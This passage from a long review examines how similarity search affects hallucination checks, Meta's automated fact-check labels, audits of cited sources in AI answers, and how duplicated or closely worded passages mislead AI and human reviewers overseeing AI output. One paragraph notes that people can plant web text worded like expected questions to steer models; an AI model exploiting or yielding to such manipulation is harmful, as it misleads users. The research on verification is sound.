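| GPT-6 Astra | Same 495 | 86% | 27% |
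| Reader A | RAGTruth | 79% | 7% |
| GauntletScore | RAGTruth | 91% | 15% |

Astra, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, wrongly flagged 27% of supported claims, while GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged only 7% on HaluEval. Part of the difference is that Astra caught more errors, but HaluEval is probably also an unusually easy test for judges. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore's false-alarm rate was 15%, compared with 88% for Sinha's similarity score at a slightly higher detection rate. These two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmark splits responses into single claims while Sinha checked whole responses, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

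Long summaries are harder to check. In one of the 11 datasets, systems check summaries of several sentences against full news articles, and 57 of the 558 summaries contain something unsupported. Reader A caught 21 of the 57, while GauntletScore, which checks one sentence at a time, caught 33. The errors that only GauntletScore caught were mostly single wrong details, including times, quantities and swapped sides. So a judge that reads the whole text at once can miss a wrong date like the one in the reservoir answer.

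Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. The models may share weaknesses, or some of those claims may be mislabelled. Every leading system also scores only about 60% on ExpertQA, one of the datasets. The labels have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training, which would inflate their scores. Both papers have commercial connections. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, and Do Rosario and Atef work for CustomGPT.ai.

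Cost is no longer a strong argument for using similarity alone. Sinha puts the price of the GPT-4o-mini judge at about 10 cents per thousand checks. In the test by Do Rosario and Atef, a thousand claims cost 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra. A higher reasoning setting raised Astra's cost to $10.70 and its balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points, but the prompt included an instruction not to write out any reasoning, which may have limited the gain.

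A checker that gives probabilities can also pass doubtful claims to a slower one. On the 35% of claims where Jev was most confident, it accepted only 2% of the unsupported ones, compared with 23% overall. Similarly, Hobbs and Hinson found that when both of GauntletScore's cheaper models were confident that a source supported a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time. That settled only 20% of the claims, and the slower frontier model had to read the rest.

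## Labels and citations attached by matching in deployed systems

Users usually can't see groundedness checks, but they can see two other results of matching: the fact-check labels on social media posts and the sources listed with AI answers. Outsiders have audited both, but they see only what a product displays and often can't tell which component went wrong. Meta has described how it used similarity to spread labels, so similarity is known to have affected where those labels appeared. It is a plausible but unconfirmed influence on which sources AI answers cite.

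### Copying a verdict to similar posts

Meta, then called Facebook, began working with independent fact-checkers in 2016. When they rated a post false, the company showed it to fewer people and added a warning label. A false image can have thousands or millions of copies, so Meta used software to find and label those too. Meta's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) describes the model, SimSearchNet, a neural network trained to detect near-exact duplicates. Images that fact-checkers had rated false went into a database. The matching system compared every image uploaded to Facebook or Instagram, billions a day, with such databases and gave any upload that matched closely enough the same label.

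In April 2020, Meta labelled about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content based on about 7,500 fact-checking articles, or roughly 6,700 pieces per article. It did not report how many of the labels came from image matching.

A label is a verdict on a claim, so copying it to another post is right only if that post makes the same claim. Meta illustrated the difficulty with three pictures. The first contained misinformation and the second was a screenshot of it, so both should have the label. The third looked nearly the same, but its banner text contained no misinformation, so the system had to exclude it. Meta published no error rate for such cases. If one in a thousand of April's warnings had been wrong, 50,000 harmless posts would have carried one that month.

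Meta's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) introduced an improved version, SimSearchNet++, which handled crops, blurs and screenshots better. For images that contain text, it added a check based on optical character recognition, which reads the words in a picture. Meta gave few details, but comparing the words could distinguish two banners with different wording even if the images around them are almost identical.

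Meta sent reworded claims to fact-checkers for review instead of labelling them automatically. It used sentence embeddings and a model that recognises objects in pictures to find posts with the same message in another form, such as "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe". Meta acknowledged that a small change can make the difference between truth and misinformation. Letting software label the near-duplicates while people judged the reworded posts was sensible, because embeddings do badly on minimal pairs.

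### Altered posts that escaped

In October 2020, the campaign group Avaaz reported that many altered copies of debunked claims on Facebook had no label. According to CNN (2020), Avaaz compiled a list of debunked claims and searched for them with CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned analysis tool. The sample was 1,776 posts that fact-checkers had found false or misleading, according to MPR News' *Tiny changes let false claims about COVID-19, voting evade Facebook fact checks* (2020). Of these, 738 (nearly 42%) had no label.

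In *How Facebook’s AI is failing American voters ahead of Election Day* (2020), Avaaz reported that changing the background image, cropping the picture or writing the claim out as text was often enough to keep a post from being labelled. Avaaz estimated that the unlabelled posts had received 142 million views. Six days after it sent them to Facebook, 4% had a label, 3% appeared to be gone and 93% were still up without a label. Facebook told VICE News that the findings "don't accurately reflect the actions we've taken".

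The 42% is not the matching system's error rate. Some of the labelled posts may have been originals that fact-checkers rated directly, which would make the matching look better than it was. On the other hand, Avaaz was looking for variants that had gone unlabelled, so its sample may contain too few of the exact copies that the system handles best.

Columbia Journalism Review published a similar test by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. In the first five days of October 2020, Facebook's ten US partners debunked more than seventy claims. The researchers found over 1,100 posts that repeated these claims, and fewer than half had labels. One series of memes listed states that had supposedly become mask-free. The originals had labels, but some versions with an extra state or a different order did not. In one case, the only change was from "WY" to "Wyoming".

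Facebook confirmed that it used technology to find near-identical versions, but it didn't explain the misses. An overly strict cutoff could have caused them. Kathleen McKeown, a language processing researcher at Columbia, thought such cases should not be hard to match and guessed that the volume of posts was the problem. A later Avaaz report gives her guess some support, because it found that Facebook had missed exact copies as well as variants. Exact copies should get the highest possible similarity score, so a poor similarity measure is unlikely to explain why Facebook missed them.

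A looser cutoff could also have put warnings on accurate posts. Suppose someone corrected the mask meme by deleting the states that still required masks. The corrected list might resemble the false one about as closely as the "Wyoming" version did, so a cutoff loose enough to catch that version could also flag the correction. Neither Avaaz nor the Tow Center could measure this kind of error, because both searched only for posts that contained debunked claims.

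### Meta's programme in late 2026

Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in April 2025. New fact-check labels would no longer appear there, according to the Meta announcement quoted by Social Media Today. Community Notes, which users write and rate, replaced them. The programme continues in other countries, but Meta wants to replace it in parts of Latin America too. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in September 2026 and gave no date for the change. During the test, the professional programme continues and the public can't see the notes, according to Loupia's *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (2026).

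Meta's Community Notes mostly cover different posts from those that fact-checkers covered. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. He found that 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% for the equivalent programme on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many US posts a day as it did under the old programme. Both findings can be true if users write notes on claims that fact-checkers didn't check. Meta's oversight board, which the company funds to review its moderation, opposes replacing fact-checking with notes, partly because the notes often rely on professional fact-checks.

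### A search answer that lost its "do not"

The NevIR paper, which introduced the negation test, includes a screenshot of a Google result about what to do when someone has a seizure. The result listed holding the person down, putting something in their mouth, giving CPR during the seizure, and giving food or water. The list came from a University of Utah Health page that said not to do these things.

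Weller and colleagues attribute the result to Google's failure to catch the negation. They cite no account from Google of how its software chose the text, so similarity is only a plausible cause. The page ranking was probably not at fault, since the search found a relevant page with sound advice. The error came when the software extracted a list from that page but left out the words telling readers to avoid everything on it. A similarity score might have picked the list as the closest match to the question, but a simple rule for extracting lists could have produced the same result.

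A groundedness check that read only the extracted list would also have missed the error. The list contains "Hold the person down", so a good NLI model would label that instruction as supported. The same can happen in any system that splits pages into short passages before searching them, if a heading and its list end up in different passages. Preventing this requires keeping the heading with the list or checking the answer against the whole page. One screenshot can't show how common such errors are.

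### How often cited pages support AI answers

Many AI products now search the web and list their sources. The most common design is an embedding search over short chunks of text, according to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. Whether a particular commercial product works this way is usually unknown.

An early audit, SourceCheckup, tested whether cited sources supported the medical statements in AI answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the audit found that valid links did not ensure that an answer was fully supported, even when the model had retrieved documents. Full support is a strict standard for a long answer. If each of ten statements independently has a 95% chance of being supported, all ten will be supported only about 60% of the time.

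Three more audits followed. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examine the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results.

| Audit | Sample | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
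| EBU and BBC | News answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | Journalists | 31% of answers had a serious sourcing problem |
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in Google's summaries, March–April 2026 | A language model | 11.0% of claims lacked support |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited statements in Google's health summaries, September 2026 | A trained classifier | 52.9% of statements lacked support, or about 43% after correction |

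The EBU figure is the share of whole answers that journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged to have sourcing problems. EBU (2025) counts missing attributions as sourcing problems, along with misleading and incorrect ones, so the figure is not a share of unsupported statements. It is also an average across products that differ widely. EBU and BBC report a rate of 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%. The problem was therefore probably specific to how Gemini chose or displayed sources.

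The EBU study also served as a re-test of a BBC study from February 2025. According to ASIS International, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had a significant issue of some kind in the BBC study, and the comparable figure in the EBU study was 37%.

Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending searches and collected the 7,583 summaries that appeared. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the summaries into single claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages that its summary cited. It classified 7.0% of claims as absent from the cited pages, 2.7% as contradicted by them, and 1.4% as claims on which the pages disagreed. Human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. The 7.0% may be somewhat too high because the researchers did not read cited pages on YouTube and other social media, which include three of the five sites that Google cited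 most.

Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of realistic health conversations. Their classifier, HallOumi, marked only 47.1% of the cited statements as supported. But it was too strict, marking 54 of 100 statements as supported when people who checked the same statements marked 67. The researchers used this comparison to correct the overall rate to 56.7%, with a margin of error from about 45% to 69%.

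The same 100 statements allow another correction. People accepted 94% of the statements that HallOumi had accepted and 35% of those it had rejected. Applying these shares to the full set gives

$$0.471\times0.94+0.529\times0.35\approx0.63$$

Perhaps 37–43% of the cited statements lacked support. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all the statements in the summaries.

Even the lower figure of 37% is more than three times the 11% that Xu and colleagues found in the same product. Some of the difference comes from the questions. Only 74 of the 7,583 summaries in the earlier audit were about health, and more than a third were about sport, whereas the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often required a complicated answer. Xu and colleagues also used a looser test, accepting a claim if any page cited in the summary supported it. Agnoli and colleagues looked for support in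 the pages attached to the particular statement, so a correct statement with the wrong link could pass the looser test but fail theirs.

The choice of classifier is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In an evaluation featured in The New York Times, the company Oumi used HallOumi to check Google summaries on other questions. It found support for 67% of statements, 20 points more than in the health audit.

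### Which faults a similarity check could catch

A cited page can fail to support a statement because it is about something else, covers the subject without addressing the statement, or contradicts it. The Tow Center and the Google audit by Xu and colleagues give examples of all three.

| Fault | Observed case | Would a similarity check flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Off topic | On a post about Donald Trump and an oxygen device, two of the three related articles that Facebook showed had nothing to do with the claim | Usually |
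| On topic but silent | Google's summary said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, but the cited pages named other sellers | Rarely |
| Contradictory | Google's summary said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the cited pages described a flyby | Rarely |

The last column is a prediction from the laboratory results, since none of the audits tested a similarity check. In the laboratory tests, similarity scores easily detected answers to the wrong question but often missed a changed detail. The pages about Coachella tickets and Artemis II would probably score high because they cover the same subjects as the statements. A groundedness check that processes the page and the statement together is much more likely to catch both errors.

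The audit of trending searches gives a rough limit on how many failures a similarity check could catch. In 63% of the failures, the cited pages did not address the claim. If a similarity check caught all of these and nothing else, it would miss the other 37%, which were contradicted claims and claims with conflicting sources. The actual share missed would depend on how many of the 63% involved off-topic pages, which Xu and colleagues did not measure separately.

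The health audit groups all three faults under "unsupported", but in its main example the cited sources are silent on the claim. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's summary said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

Choosing more reputable websites would not necessarily help. Xu and colleagues found that source quality was largely independent of whether the sources supported the claims. A reliable medical site can have a page on head injuries that doesn't mention keeping the child awake.

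### Why the displayed answer does not reveal the cause

The advice to keep the child awake could have reached the summary in several ways. The search might have returned pages that were close to the question but didn't contain the answer. It might have returned the right page, which the model then failed to cite. Or the model might have written the advice from memory, and the software then looked for matching pages. The reader would see the same statement and the same links in each case. Similarity search could be responsible in the first and last cases, but keyword search could produce the same errors.

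Agnoli and colleagues found some evidence that the answers did not depend much on the sources. They graded the summaries against criteria that physicians wrote for each question. Summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate, and those without citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. The model may have relied mainly on what it learned in training. But the sources might also have been out of date, or the software might have added them after the model wrote the answer. The researchers say they can't distinguish between these explanations.

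The list of citations is also an incomplete record of the search. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes research showing that the pages an assistant appears to visit can differ from those it cites. An auditor who finds a useless citation therefore doesn't know whether the search also returned better pages.

Researchers can get more information by calling a model directly through a company's programming interface, but the model may behave differently there than in the company's product. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared direct calls with the products on questions about mental health. Called directly, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for only 50.3% of 380 requests. It cited 21 websites in English, compared with 641 for ChatGPT. Google's model cited 457 websites, compared with 468 for Google's product, although similar totals don't prove that the two used the same search method.

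Agnoli and colleagues suggest comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval. That would show whether the retrieved pages improve the advice, but not why the software chose them. A researcher would need the full list of candidate pages and their scores to tell whether the software ranked a page with no relevant information above a useful one because it was closer in embedding space. Google's summaries don't show the list or the scores.

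## How retrieval errors become misplaced confidence in verification and AI oversight

A person or another AI system sometimes checks AI output by searching for evidence and judging each claim from the passages retrieved. The reviewer often can't tell when the search has missed important passages, including ones that refute the claim, so false claims can look safe. Retrieving several copies of one report makes weak evidence look strong. The damage also depends on how the reviewer uses the passages, which researchers have measured for both language models and people.

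### Reviewers who work from search results

"Deep research" tools write long reports with many citations, and researchers have built automatic checkers for these reports. The one in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) pairs every claim with each source it cites and uses a language model to judge whether the source supports the claim. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) argues that citation checks skip uncited claims and test only whether a page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Its own checker is an AI agent that splits a report into segments, extracts statements about things such as numbers, dates and people, and searches for outside evidence on each one. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a similar agent and a benchmark whose labels can change. When a checker's verdict differs from a label, the checker has to submit evidence, and an auditor settles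 the dispute before any model receives a score.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) treat human fact-checking of AI answers as a test case for overseeing AI systems that may one day surpass the people checking them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked paid raters to check the accuracy of sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, with varying amounts of help from an AI that searches the web.

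According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark audits the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the source passage, and the source's reliability. Researchers therefore have to combine tests of single steps to learn how a retrieval error affects the final verdict.

### When nothing turns up against a claim

Suppose a reviewer looks for evidence against a claim and finds none. If the claim is false, the search finds a refutation with probability $r$, and the verifier, human or AI, recognises it with probability $s$. The reviewer therefore finds nothing with probability $1-rs$. Assume that every false claim has a refutation on file and that true claims never raise a false alarm. Bayes's theorem then gives

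$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid\text{nothing found})}{P(\text{true}\mid\text{nothing found})}=(1-rs)\times\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}$$

If a claim has a 50% chance of being false and the verifier has $s=0.9$, an empty result multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 0.874 when $r=0.14$ and by 0.19 when $r=0.9$. The chance that the claim is false falls to about 47% in the first case and about 16% in the second, although the reviewer sees the same empty result in both.

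These numbers are illustrative. 0.14 is about equal to the best contradiction scores at TREC BioGen, but those scores may understate $r$ because they seem to include sentences that no paper contradicts.

Assuming that every false claim has a refutation on file overstates how informative an empty result is. If only half of false claims have one, the factor for $r=0.9$ becomes $1-0.5\times0.81=0.595$, and the chance that the claim is false falls to 37% instead of 16%. False alarms matter less for empty results. If they are equally common for true and false claims, they cancel out and the factor is still $1-rs$. But they weaken a positive result. With false alarms on 10% of claims, an apparent refutation raises the chance of falsehood from 50% to only about 68% when $r=0.14$, and to about 89% when $r=0.9$.

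The errors add up over a long report. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, ten of them false, and the collection holds a refutation of each false one. On average, the reviewer catches one of the ten with $r=0.14$ and eight with $r=0.9$. A reader who sees only the label "checked" can't tell these reviews apart.

A good search also achieves little if $s$ is low. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that conflicting evidence tended to lower language models' confidence, but not by a statistically significant amount.

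A check limited to the cited pages has an $r$ close to zero, because writers seldom cite pages that refute their own claims. Cited pages that support a claim still count in its favour, but finding no contradictions in the cited pages adds almost no further evidence.

### One report counted five times

Suppose five retrieved pages support a claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the pages are independent, the ratios multiply to 32, and a reviewer who started at 50% confidence should move to 97%. If all five reprint the same report, their combined ratio is still 2, and the reviewer should only move to 67%.

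Reports with a shared source often fall between these cases, because each adds something of its own. In a standard model with normally distributed errors, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite, $k$ reports whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five reports and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.7 reports, for a combined ratio of about 3 to 1.

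Similarity search makes the problem worse because copies of a text have nearly the same embedding, so if one copy ranks high, the others do too. Five reprints can fill the first five places and push a refutation that would have come second down to sixth. A reviewer who reads only the first five results then overcounts the support and misses the refutation.

Copies are common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the links came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or syndication. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices, but removing such text left the share of linked articles at 18.9%.

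In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) measured the resulting overconfidence. AI agents extracted information from synthetic documents, and a program combined their reports as if they were independent. The true value lay inside the program's stated range 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports from the same document.

### How language models count copies

Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models make this mistake, using false claims about invented people so that the models could not rely on memory. The table shows the share of these claims each model accepted as true.

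| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The copies had a large effect on the two small models, and the note didn't undo it. The rises for the Gemini models were not statistically significant, though Flash had little room to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently treated the note as a warning instead of counting the copies as one report. Its rate with the note was zero, well below the 64% for a single report, and it also rejected true claims with the same note. Ten copies persuaded the small models less often than three did, so they weren't simply counting copies.

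Newer models can correctly weigh reports that depend on each other when they have the necessary facts. Shao and colleagues gave models puzzles with two sources and three reports from each. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from the same source depended on each other, so every puzzle had an exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, gave three identical copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports. Each report was right 65% of the time, so the copies together supported odds of about 1.9 to 1, but Haiku treated them as supporting about 6 to 1. Web pages don't state these probabilities, and many give no sign that they share a source. For the best models, identifying copies is probably harder than discounting them.

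*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models strongly discounted exact repetitions, so the effect of repetition evidently varies with the model and the test. It also found that naming a source changed how much weight models gave a message, even when nothing authenticated the source.

Repeated text can also influence a model more than the number of sources does. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting facts from a government agency and a social media account. Showing the account's table twice made the models favour the account, although the second table added no new source. When the researchers instead named two accounts above a single table, the models still favoured the agency.

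Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, found a related effect without repeating any text. Splitting 160 words of evidence from one source into four records, instead of presenting them as one, raised the models' preference for the side the evidence supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging evidence from four separate sources into one record lowered that preference by 9 to 32 points. The four models were small, but most retrieval systems cut pages into chunks before searching them, so an engineer who chooses a chunk size to improve the search may also be changing how much each page counts in the verdict.

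### Passages that persuade because they are close

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested which of two conflicting web passages models followed when answering contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Every model except GPT-4 followed passages considerably more often when their embeddings were closer to the question. Adding a line saying that the text was about the question also made models more likely to follow a passage, but adding scientific references did not.

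The search selected passages for closeness to the question, and the models then favoured the closest of them. A model that does this tends to repeat the search's errors instead of correcting them. People who plant text online can exploit this by wording their text like the questions they expect. The result may not hold for current models, because those in the experiment, including Llama 2 and an early version of Claude, are long out of date, and GPT-4 was already an exception.

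*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested larger sets of conflicting documents, using 500 questions with an average of about 5.5 documents each. Many questions have several right answers because the name in the question belongs to more than one person or thing, and some of the documents are false or irrelevant. Llama 3.3 had the best score with standard retrieval methods, at 32.6%. Scores fell as the number of documents supporting each answer became more unequal. A right answer supported by one document is apparently at a disadvantage against an answer supported by three, even when the extra documents add no information.

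### How people treat cited answers

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask their own questions and showed them ChatGPT's answers with zero, one or five links. Participants trusted answers more when they had links, even links picked at random from other people's questions, although they trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant ones. They checked a link for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and a check may have involved only hovering the mouse over a number to see the web address.

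Even the relevant links were only the top results from the software's Google search for pages related to ChatGPT's finished answer. The paper describes no test of whether those pages supported the answer, so a good match was enough to increase trust.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 4,927 Americans. Links again raised trust in AI answers, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), another user study, found that trust in answers based on retrieved documents did not always match the quality of the answers.

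People did better when their job was to check. Jain and colleagues gave their raters the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was correct, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference (61.5% without it and 64.0% with it).

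When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% if the AI was right but was significantly lower than that of unassisted raters if it was wrong. Showing them two AI arguments, one for each verdict, gave no improvement.

In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy. In the paper's main result, the AI rated the sentences it was confident about and people rated the rest. Accuracy was 89.3% when those people worked unassisted and 91.3% when they saw evidence. But the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round, so practice may account for some of the difference.

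The experiment also doesn't show how raters cope when a search misses the refuting evidence. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, not by whether its evidence was complete, and they acknowledge that a wrong verdict can accompany sound evidence.

### Searching for both sides

The most direct way to raise $r$ is to search for evidence against the claim as well as for it. The gain depends on whether the second search returns different pages. If each search has a 50% chance of finding a refutation and the two are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one will find it. If they return the same pages, the chance stays at 50%. Wan and colleagues searched Google for positive and negative versions of each question and found that the results overlapped significantly.

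A reviewer could compare the two lists with almost no effort to see whether the second search added anything. A retriever trained to find opposing evidence should add more, if its training also keeps it on topic.

### Removing duplicates

Duplicates need a separate repair. Metales and colleagues inserted true and false claims into real news articles, grouped the articles that their software identified as copies, and showed the model one report from each group. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell in every test with copies:

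- from 57% to 9% for ordinary reprints
- from 67% to 14% for copies that an AI had reworded
- from 67% to 34% for reworded copies with invented details

The first result makes the method look better than it is, because the same software had found those reprints. The method also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had relied more on repetition. It had no effect on false claims from two sources that coordinated without copying each other.

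Embeddings are poor at distinguishing copies from independent reports. Across the similarity models that Metales and colleagues tested, independent reports of an event had median similarities of 0.84–0.94 to the original article, while AI rewrites of that article had 0.89–0.98. Their software instead measured how many of a report's names, dates and figures were missing from the earlier one. It caught 91% of the rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists wrote from a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details.

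Bara found the same weakness in a program that grouped reports by similarity. Changing the wording shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources shifted it by 0.04. A system that removes duplicates this way could discard independent confirmation and keep reworded copies.

Telling the model to count each source once is simpler but can make it less accurate. Shao and colleagues found that the instruction helped Haiku when the reports from a source were copies, but hurt Haiku, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol when the reports' errors were independent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had been weighting the reports correctly until the instruction led them to ignore most of them.

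### Judging each passage separately

A verifier can also judge what each passage supports separately before combining the results, so that a passage's rank and the number of similar passages have less influence. Wang and colleagues gave each document to a separate copy of the model, let the copies debate, and had another copy combine their answers. With Llama 3.3, this improved accuracy by up to 15.8 percentage points on a test with misleading documents. The method requires a model call for every document in every round of debate.

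Separate judging can raise $s$, although even the best judges still misclassify about one claim in five. It can't raise $r$, so if the search returns only decoys like those in ColDeR, the judge has no evidence to work with.

### Reporting what a search failed to find

A reviewer can make an empty result more informative by recording the queries, the collection and the number of passages read. The record should also include an estimate of $rs$, which a team can get by running the system on false claims whose refutations are known to be in the collection. If the system catches 30 of 200, $rs$ is about 0.15, and an empty result should reduce the odds of falsehood by only 15%. The main difficulty is collecting test claims that resemble the real ones, since an estimate from easy claims would be too high. The studies above didn't test whether such a record changes how far people trust a result.

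Allowing "not enough information" as a verdict helps when the passages don't settle the claim, but it can fail when passages are duplicated. When phi4 could answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the false claims with one report, but accepted 96% of them as true with three copies of it. Some models hardly use the option. When Schuster and colleagues offered it for pairs of equally plausible but contradictory tables with no named sources, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%.

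Companies may also have a reason to avoid showing doubt. Li and Aral tested answers with coloured highlighting that marked how confident the AI was in each part. The highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the answers, whether it showed high or low confidence.
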